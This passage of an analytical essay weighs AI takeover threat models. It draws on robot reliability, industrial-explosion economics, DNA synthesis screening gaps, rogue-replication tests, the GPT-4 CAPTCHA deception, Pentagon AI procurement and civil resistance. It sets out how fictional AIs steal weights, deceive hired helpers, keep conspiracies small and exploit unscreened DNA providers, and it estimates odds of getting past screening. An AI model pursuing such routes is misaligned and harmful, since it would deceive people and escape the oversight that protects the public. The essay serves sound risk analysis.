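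There is little evidence about how reliable humanoid robots are, and most of it comes from the manufacturers. In November the Chinese company AgiBot had six humanoids staff a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. According to *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026), they handled 1,730 tasks and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one couldn't stock shelves and one walked out of the shop after it couldn't get round a full rubbish bin. In the same week two of Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours without a reported malfunction, but the company wouldn't say how many parts they sorted.

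The American company Figure tested endurance more directly by having its robot walk on a treadmill for nine days. The robot took 1.2 million steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), but it was plugged into a power cable throughout, and walking doesn't test the hands. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns against judging progress from demonstration videos, since a company may show the one success in a hundred attempts. AgiBot's failures in the shop are more informative for that reason.

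Repair strongly affects whether anyone would buy such machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it broke down for good after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000. At half human efficiency, it would take twelve weeks to break even. In November, *The Economist* named reliability, durability and cost as the main obstacles, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026). AgiBot, which had made 20,000 humanoids by September, calls building a prototype, producing it in quantity and maintaining it for years "entirely separate challenges" in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

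These robots are far from able to run a mine. But Agent-5 would have robots at least this good to work with, and if a superintelligence could halve their breakdowns and double their speed through better software, they would become more economical without any new hardware.

### The industrial explosion

*AI 2027* bases its growth figures partly on the work of Forethought, a research organisation that uses the term "industrial explosion" for very rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines. Factories today have to find human workers. If robots do the work instead, factories can build their own workers, and the robots made in one year add to the labour available the next.

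*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, divides the process into three phases: human labour directed by AI, then machines that can reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing that places individual atoms. The zones of 2028 belong to the first phase, when a refusal by workers would do the most damage.

Binder estimated the speed of the second phase from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. If machines did all the labour and the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology, so the result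 doesn't depend on superintelligence.

Binder's figures support *AI 2027*'s doubling time of about a year for a robot economy, but only once everything has been automated. Binder expects the build-up to take longer. Electricity generation would need about four years to double for the first time, and robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. Investors would outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, and factories might employ more people for a time. The figures don't support *AI 2027*'s account of the first six months, which relies on superintelligent management.

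*AI 2027* considers much faster growth possible later. A modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, while some plants and insects double in weeks and some algae in hours. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for weekly doubling. Grass can copy itself that quickly from sunlight, water and soil, so the laws of physics allow it. But no one has yet built a machine that copies itself at all, and we can't infer from grass how long it would take to invent a factory that could do the same.

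Binder also doubts that governments would prevent an industrial explosion. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move next door, and if the United States refused them, China might not. Binder expects that "someone would say yes." One willing country would be enough, just as one willing seller among twenty would be, so the permission for the zones is easier to replace than it looks in the plot. But moving to another country takes time, and the new host would still need ports, power stations and people who will take the jobs.

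### What the slow steps cost

A simple formula shows how far people and physical processes can hold back a fast AI. Suppose that a share h of a job's time goes on waiting for them, and that AI makes everything else s times faster. Then:

speed-up = 1/(h + (1−h)/s)

A building project might take 100 days without AI, including 20 days for deliveries, inspections and waiting for concrete to set (h = 0.2). If AI does the other 80 days' work 100 times faster (s = 100), that work takes 0.8 days and the project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than 5 times faster. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law.

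With those values, a factory conversion that normally takes nine months would take just under two. If half the time were unavoidable waiting, it would take about four and a half months, and the zones would have almost no time left in 2028 to reach full production. Nobody has measured h for a robot factory, but the scenario depends on it being low.

The usual reply is that a capable AI would lower h by redesigning the process so that fewer steps have to wait. In the example, cutting h from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the speed-up from 4.8 to about 17, while making the AI ten times faster at the original h raises it only to 5. An AI trying to speed up the process would therefore work on the slow steps first. The economic zones are an attempt to do that, since waiving the rules removes the wait for permits and inspections.

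Physical steps can also be simplified. Binder suggests bolting tools directly onto robot arms, so that no hand has to hold them. Denain and Rivière note that software has let simple grippers do precise work, which would reduce the demand for scarce small gears. Chip production might be simplified too. Machines that draw circuits with an electron beam are much slower than ASML's but simpler to build, and an AI that didn't care about cost could use a vast number of them.

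This reply is persuasive over several years but weaker over six months. Somebody has to build each redesigned machine, run it and find out which part wears out first, and those trials are themselves slow. Simulation can replace some of them, but it depends on existing measurements. The first factories in the zones would have the highest h, because people would staff them and the designs would be untested.

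Binder has another answer for tasks that machines can't do at all. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Extra workers would ease a labour shortage, but they wouldn't speed up steps that take a fixed time, such as waiting for concrete to set. The argument also assumes that the workers are willing. A task that makes up 5 per cent of the work adds little to the total cost, but if it is essential and everyone refuses to do it, production stops. In *AI 2027*, a few niche industries still supply the robot economy in late 2029, less than a year before the AIs kill the people who work in them. The story leaves open what those industries make and whether the robots needed it.

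## Laboratories, suppliers and hired helpers

The workers in *AI 2027*'s economic zones know they take orders from an AI, and their governments approve. An AI without government approval would have to find help among strangers, who might fill an order or run an errand without knowing who requested it.

### Sable's helpers

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, relies heavily on strangers. After its copies steal the model from its developer, it obtains 2,000 processors through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server time, according to SuperSummary. Copies of the public version then spend two months quietly collecting money and contacts. The table lists the people this requires. The last column is inferred from the plot.

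| What Sable does | Who has to help | What they probably believe |
|---|---|---|
| Works as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video in interviews | Employers | They have hired a person |
| Runs social media accounts through human proxies | The proxies | They are helping an online friend or client |
| Puts advanced robots in a remote barn | A go-between and whoever sells the robots | A private buyer wants them |
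| Bribes researchers | Scientists with laboratory access | Someone with something to hide is paying them |
| Funds questionable laboratories abroad | Their directors | They have found a generous donor |
| Promotes laboratory robots and AI-run laboratory software | Laboratory managers | They are buying better equipment |

Only the bribed scientists need to know they are doing something wrong, and even they don't need to know that an AI is paying them. Sable also tries every route to a laboratory at once, so a scientist who turns down a bribe blocks only one.

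The virus eventually comes from a virology institute in San Francisco. The police arrest a researcher, who says that his AI suggested making a beneficial virus to cure several diseases. His records show that the open-source model repeatedly warned him against it. A distracted security monitor and noisy neighbours acting on a dare from an AI cult help the virus spread, and the researcher mistakes his symptoms for stress. The authorities catch one of the helpers, but by then the virus is out and the evidence points away from Sable.

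*AI 2027* needs far less of this help. Its AIs release their biological weapon in 2030, when they already have a robot economy, so they don't need an outside laboratory. People gave the necessary help two years earlier, when they built the factories. Clymer's U3 also uses a biological weapon, but that story lasts only two years. Unless robots advanced very quickly, people would have to supply and staff its laboratories, probably believing they were working for an ordinary client.

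### Firms that make DNA to order

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA within days. Careful companies first compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that most jurisdictions enforce these checks mainly through export controls, which penalise a company only for sending dangerous DNA abroad without a licence.

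In a test first made public in 2024, researchers at MIT used a pseudonym to order DNA from the 1918 influenza virus and the poison ricin, with the knowledge of law enforcement. They designed the orders to be recognisable to any company following American government guidance. According to *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026), 36 of 38 providers shipped the DNA. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that the customer was authorised, and only for the ricin. Several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the providers, the researchers tried eight American ones again, and all eight shipped.

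Several members of the industry's screening consortium told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because the sale was legal. They said they couldn't ask for authorisation without losing customers to less careful competitors. The failure was therefore partly commercial, and Edison and colleagues offer some evidence that a law would correct it. After France's rules on such sales became widely known in 2024, the companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools they had previously declined, including free ones.

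The researchers did not come close to making a weapon, and producing an infectious virus from DNA is harder than anything they attempted. They also left out Chinese providers, which have an estimated 40 per cent of the world market.

Screening software can also fail to recognise a dangerous order. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2025, in which researchers used AI to redesign a toxin and found that existing screening tools did not detect the new versions. They worked with DNA companies and software makers on a fix before publishing, which happened because the people who found the flaw reported it. The updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The designs were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

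### The law at the end of 2026

US policy on screening has changed more than once. A rule requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen was due to take effect in April 2025, but a new executive order overrode it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (described by the think tank FAI in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

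The White House published a replacement policy on 5 November, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy DNA from certified suppliers, which have to screen orders with government-tested software, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

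It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and an AI spending stolen money would be a private customer. Companies that sell to both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, but they aren't required to. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States still has no single law on biosecurity, and that the only enforceable legal penalties apply to listed agents and toxins.

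Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Up to one in five would still not do so, and the arithmetic for many sellers in the section on chips suggests that an AI would soon find one of them. If it picked five providers at random, and those that screened always caught the order, it would have a 67 per cent chance of reaching at least one that didn't screen. But that assumes the AI can keep trying after a refusal. If the first refusal brought the police, the AI would effectively have one attempt, with a 20 per cent chance of success.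 The duty to report suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as the duty to refuse them. It also helps if customers can't tell which providers are careless, which is another of Sentinel Bio's aims.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) call the new policy a big step but warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless someone updates them. They work for Sentinel Bio, which has long championed screening, and they say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust. They are also starting a programme on contract research companies and automated laboratories, which Sable might use if it couldn't bribe a scientist.

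### Beginners and experts at the bench

Someone then has to do the laboratory work. AI could already answer difficult questions about it in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result didn't establish whether an untrained person could do the work with such a model's help.

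In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. That is about four people compared with five, so chance could easily explain the difference.

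Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures and needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. A trial with so few successes could have missed a modest benefit. Still, roughly 94 per cent of all participants failed, even though they had a working laboratory and no need for secrecy.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which helped explain the lack of uplift. The result therefore doesn't establish that laboratory skill can't be learned from a screen. Models released in 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with one now, but it is better evidence that practical skill still matters. In September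 2026, Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that professional researchers also use AI a great deal but get less help from it at the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* may help explain why, since everyday experiments produce failures, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Unlike these beginners, the person Sable uses already works at a virology institute. The biologist Kevin Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills to assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). An AI could try to recruit one of them instead of training a novice, but an expert is more likely than a novice to recognise what the work is for. In the story, this problem is avoided because the expert is given a false reason to think the virus is good.

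Even willing experts often fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money, its own laboratories and a member with graduate training in virology. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, but none is known to have killed anyone, although the cult did kill people with nerve gas. An adviser with the knowledge of a modern AI might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, but its members would still have had to do the work.

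### Money, accounts and a name

An AI has to pay its helpers, so it must earn or steal money and keep it somewhere. Researchers use the term "rogue replication" for the broader problem of AI copies that spread outside anyone's control, get money and use it to run more copies.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs copying themselves into a very large population. One possible source of income was email fraud against businesses. Americans reported losing about $2.9 billion to this fraud in 2023, according to the FBI, so AIs that took 5% of that would have about $145 million a year. The victims would be unwitting helpers, since someone at each company has to approve the transfer. The analysis was about what future models might do, and no model in 2024 could have done all of it.

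The UK's AI Security Institute published a set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), copying the model to new computers, obtaining money and staying in operation. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. It could rent computers from a cloud provider but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

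By December 2025 the institute had reported that success rates on its replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, because a model would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model that can retry failed steps has better odds, as long as its failures don't alert anyone. The results are also a year old, and in 2026 AI agents have broken into real companies.

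### AI agents that hire people

The best-known case of an AI obtaining a stranger's help dates from 2023. Researchers testing GPT-4 had it ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep robots out of websites. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The case shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone in a short conversation, but not that it could have arranged the job alone, because a researcher had to operate the website for it.

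Later agents have had more independence. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office for about a month, while staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. At one point Claude told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In 2026 Andon Labs put another agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco. That agent advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people, whom Andon Labs formally employed.

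The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents book people for physical errands. A *Wired* reporter who signed up found little real work and a lot of publicity for AI start-ups. But many people offered their services knowing that the client might be a machine, so an AI may not need to pretend to be human to get someone to collect a parcel.

In each case, a person or company had set up the experiment and could be held responsible for it. The cases show that people will do small, harmless-looking jobs for an AI, which is evidence for the roles of the proxies and the go-between in Sable's story, but not for the scientists' role. None shows an AI recruiting helpers for its own secret purposes.

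### Remote workers who were someone else

There is much better evidence that employers can be deceived about whom they have hired. For several years North Korea has earned money by placing its citizens in remote technology jobs under false or stolen identities. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. According to the Department of Justice, her scheme got workers into 309 American companies, used the stolen identities of 68 people and brought in more than $17 million. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases in which North Koreans got such jobs in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as the year before.

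KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to spot deception, hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. It discovered the deception when the new employee's laptop began loading malware, and cut off access the same evening.

Nobody knows what share of employers these applicants fool. The 309 companies are the ones investigators found, and nobody has counted those that turned the applicants away or are still paying them. But the cases show that hundreds of employers, some of them large, kept paying workers whose identities were false. Many probably had no complaint about the work, so they had little reason to look closely. Sable's freelancing also depends on satisfied clients not looking closely at who they are paying.

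The comparison is weaker in other ways. The North Korean workers are real people who can appear on camera, and they have a government's support and accomplices abroad. The woman in Arizona kept more than 90 company laptops in her home so that the workers would seem to be in the United States, and investigators could search a house. An AI would have to recruit someone like her or find employers who don't send out equipment. An employer who misses a false name has only paid for some programming, and a laboratory may not be as easy to mislead about a dangerous experiment.

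### How many people can keep a secret

Each additional helper might talk, make a mistake or get caught. If each has an independent chance q of exposing the plan, n helpers will all keep it secret with probability (1−q)^n. If q is 2 per cent, the plan would stay secret 82 per cent of the time with ten helpers, 36 per cent with 50 and 13 per cent with 100, so an AI would do well to use few people.

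The result depends almost entirely on q, for which there is little evidence. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes estimated a comparable figure at about four in a million per person per year, using three secrets that eventually came out, including the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed. At that rate, 100 helpers would almost certainly keep a secret for decades. But Grimes chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, and most of the people in his cases were employees with careers to protect. Strangers hired online, with no loyalty to the client, would presumably be less discreet.

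Such helpers would also have less to reveal. The go-between who puts robots in a barn can tell the police only about the barn. To expose Sable, an investigator would have to connect the barn with a donation to a foreign laboratory and a freelancer who never appears in person, each of which falls under a different agency or country. Someone would need to collect the evidence in one place, much as Hugging Face's security system did with its weak signals. Joshua and colleagues want to build ways to report signs of misuse to the authorities, which they consider an increasingly important addition to refusing orders.

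### From a pandemic to extinction

Even a successful biological attack might not kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organisation RAND considered whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out but thought it would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, spread out and adaptable. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive.

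RAND's researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to intend it, control important physical systems, keep itself running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoided detection. They expected most routes to extinction to take a long time, giving people a chance to notice and respond. Until the AI could run without human maintenance, it would need people's help while they could still stop it.

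Extinction is a much harder goal than takeover, and Sable doesn't attempt it with the virus. It still needs people to keep its data centres running, so it wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and most of the AI's helpers are doctors, engineers and governments rather than strangers it has to pay or deceive. They have given Sable-mini every available processor because it can design a cure for each patient.

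## Governments and armed forces that hand over authority

Governments in *AI 2027* hand over more authority than those in the Sable story, but more slowly. Officials first ask Agent-5 for advice, and some months later generals accept weapons that act without human approval.

### From advice to weapons

In *AI 2027*, the President wonders in August 2027 whether it is safe to connect the AIs to military command networks. Nobody in the story asks anyone except OpenBrain, the company selling the AIs, which replies that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient.

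By December, cabinet members, powerful members of Congress and military leaders talk to Agent-5 directly. Some copies run on specially secured computers to handle classified material. Agent-5 also acts as a political go-between, passing on which senator might support its plans in return for a favour. Losing access would feel to these officials like losing both a laptop and a best friend. An official who wanted to remove Agent-5 would have to give up their own best adviser, and might well consult it before acting.

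In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each warn of the other side's weapons, and Agent-5, the American AI, warns of an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months the American military will have weapons that can resist China's. Both governments waive rules for the new factories, and senior American commanders set aside their "discomfort at taking humans out of the loop".

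*AI 2027* gives the commanders' decision a single sentence. It doesn't mention who tested the weapons, whether any officer objected or what Congress thought.

Exaggerated warnings about a rival's weapons have influenced governments before. In the late 1950s many American politicians and air force officers believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built more missiles partly because of it. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The people giving the warning didn't control that evidence, whereas in the scenario analysts would probably use Agent-5 to interpret such photographs.

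The commanders' decision is therefore plausible if all their evidence passes through Agent-5. An intelligence agency could prevent that by keeping some sources and analysts separate from Agent-5, but those analysts would work far more slowly than everyone else in a crisis where speed seems to matter most.

Cotra's agents reach the same point with less persuasion, because the armed forces may already depend on the company the agents control. The agents need the armed forces to keep buying from a trusted supplier and installing its updates, but they don't need to win over a general. Because these steps would go unnoticed, the rules for buying military software matter more than they do in *AI 2027*. Cotra doesn't say which weapons the agents would use or how.

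### How an army buys software

An American military buyer normally has to get a new system through six stages. The times below are rough, and some stages can overlap.

| Stage | Who can refuse | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Budget officials, the White House, Congress | About two years from first plans to money |
| Contract | The contracting officer or the supplier | Two or three months for a fast prototype deal, a year or more for a large competition |
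| Security accreditation | The official responsible for the network | Often 6 to 18 months |
| Testing | Military testers and an independent test office | Months for software, years for a major weapon |
| Training | Commanders who judge their units unready | Days for office software, months for a weapon |
| Command approval | The commander who would use it, and a senior panel for some autonomous weapons | No fixed time |

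A new system could easily take four or five years to get through these stages. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put the average for the largest weapons programmes at almost 12 years from start to first use. Agent-5 doesn't exist until November 2027 and enters military service in 2028, so at the usual pace it would enter service far too late for the plot.

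But Agent-5 wouldn't have to start at the beginning, because the Pentagon in *AI 2027* has been expanding its contracts with OpenBrain since late 2026. The funding, the contract and some approved networks probably exist already. OpenBrain could then deliver a new model as an update, and only testers and commanders could still refuse it. Cotra's agents would benefit in the same way.

Accreditation also protects less than its length suggests. It mainly checks that software is secure enough to connect to a network, with known holes closed and access restricted. A compromised AI company could pass honestly, because its software might have no such holes. OpenBrain's own safety team can't prove that Agent-4 is disloyal, and a network official would be unlikely to do better.

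The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, adds an extra check by requiring senior officials to review certain types before development and again before use. Commanders must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though the directive does not define "appropriate". The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent military need, which is what Agent-5 describes.

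### Removing the delays on purpose

The American government is already trying to speed up these stages without a scheming AI advising it to. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo that orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". The title uses the administration's name for the Defense Department.

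The memo treats accreditation, testing, certification and contracting as possible "blockers". It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and it directs officials to accept one another's security approvals more quickly. Under the memo, the newest AI models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that deadline becomes a main criterion for choosing it. A six-month accreditation can't meet that deadline, so officials would have to approve updates in advance or check each one much less closely.

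Hegseth also shifts the burden of proof onto people who object, much as OpenBrain does. An office that denies the Pentagon's AI chief access to data must justify the denial within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment", which could mean either agreement between offices or AI behaving as intended. In both cases, the memo tells officials who want to wait, before any particular decision comes up, that they are probably wrong.

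Some of this is justified. A second accreditation of the same software may add months without teaching anyone anything new, and a military that runs last year's model also lacks the security fixes released since. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* quotes a complaint about "unacceptably slow" timelines that officials of both parties have made for decades. The same reform would cut required documents and redundant reviews, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Defense Department Draft Memo Reveals Major Restructuring of Military Weapons Procurement*. A second review is largely redundant if the reviewer only reads the first reviewer's report, but different tests might catch something the first review missed.

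The Pentagon has also weakened testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the independent office that oversees operational tests from 94 people to 46. The office exists largely to give commanders and Congress facts about weapons that the sellers would prefer to omit.

Military staff have adopted AI quickly. GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the Pentagon's three million employees, had more than 800,000 users about a month after its launch in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Most of them presumably use it for office work. One of the seven main projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy is much closer to the fictional scenarios, because it would develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

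Even clerical uses of AI can affect who gets to object. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes an October trial of AI to classify documents. People who decide what is secret also decide which evidence other officials can see. The trial is small, but an AI that took over this work could hide an awkward report by classifying it.

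### One command for the drones

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the project's leaders set a timetable that aimed to have a nominee for its four-star commander by 7 January 2027 and the command in operation by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

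A new command of this kind requires a law, so Congress can refuse. But according to the memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Barrier Removal Board can't waive laws, but this delegation could set up part of the command without a new one.

The plan doesn't remove people from decisions to fire. Its purpose is to buy and use cheap drones faster, and people can fly drones remotely. But it would reduce the number of separate organisations that have to agree. The Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a July memo that put the funding of two existing drone groups under one manager, would do the same. An AI trying to take control of the drones would have fewer offices to persuade or deceive, but Congress can more easily question a single commander when something goes wrong.

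International rules could slow every country at once, but countries have not agreed on any. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the treaty behind the talks has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. A country can deploy such a weapon without the others' consent, so the consensus requirement hinders regulation without slowing deployment.

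Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet in large numbers. The generals in *AI 2027* would therefore be extending an existing practice. An accord finished in 2028 would come in the same year as their decision.

Governments agree more on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use them. The statement cannot be enforced, but it covers the weapons for which a mistake would matter most.

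### People who refused

The January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic was already an important supplier, and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes its Claude models as the first frontier AI on the government's classified networks. But the company refused such terms and would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). DW reported that officials had threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to make the company comply.

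The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The newsletter Popular AI (2026) stressed in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the ruling still let the military choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The California decision was still in effect at the time.

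A supplier can refuse, even under threat, but Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. Within days, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks, with what it described as similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have helped make such limits normal if they hold in practice; otherwise, the Pentagon has only changed suppliers.

An older case suggests that the effect can fade. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract expire. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the US military was using Palantir's Maven system in every combatant command. The Pentagon was also making the system's funding permanent.

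An official inside the chain of command who refuses to act can be harder to replace, because there may be no time to find somebody else. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. An automated system that passed the warning straight on would have removed that judgement. The example favours keeping humans in the loop because Petrov was right, but an officer could also mistake a real attack for a false alarm.

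### Why rulers need other people

Petrov mattered because the Soviet government couldn't run its warning system without people like him. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie had made a similar but more general argument around 1550 in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he wrote, so he depends on his subjects to watch and strike people for him. In his account, five or six people keep the tyrant in power for their own gain, 600 profit under them, and 6,000 more profit under the 600. If enough of them stopped serving, the tyrant would fall without a fight.

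The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this into a theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Rulers need authority, workers, skills, materials and the means to punish, and Sharp argued that all of these depend on obedience. Even punishment requires police officers who are willing to carry it out. People obey from habit, fear, self-interest and a sense of duty, among other reasons, and they can stop obeying.

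A seizure of power can depend on civil servants as much as on soldiers. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers seized Berlin. Many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay out money, and workers held a general strike. The coup collapsed in under a week. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. He lifted martial law about six hours later, after lawmakers got in and voted against it. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

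Rulers can sometimes get around people who refuse to cooperate. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, and troops still killed protesters. Rulers can also use foreign troops, or pay a small army with oil money and do without most of the population's help. Refusal works best when many people refuse at once and the ruler can't replace them.

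Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence between elites and everyone else. A country's military power would no longer depend on the size of its population, and its leaders would have less reason to support public education or democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, and he is mainly concerned about the people who control the AI.

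*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the obedience argument to seizures of power. In its scenarios, a small group, perhaps a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, could make AI workers loyal to them instead of the law, hide such loyalty in systems that others then adopt, or keep the most powerful AI for their own use. In each case they would no longer need the soldiers and officials who might have stopped them. Forethought recommends rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful systems for more than one institution.

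The loss of this check is gradual. Suppose machines that always obey make up a share f of a force, and a share r of its people refuse an order. The part that still carries it out is:

f + (1 − f)(1 − r)

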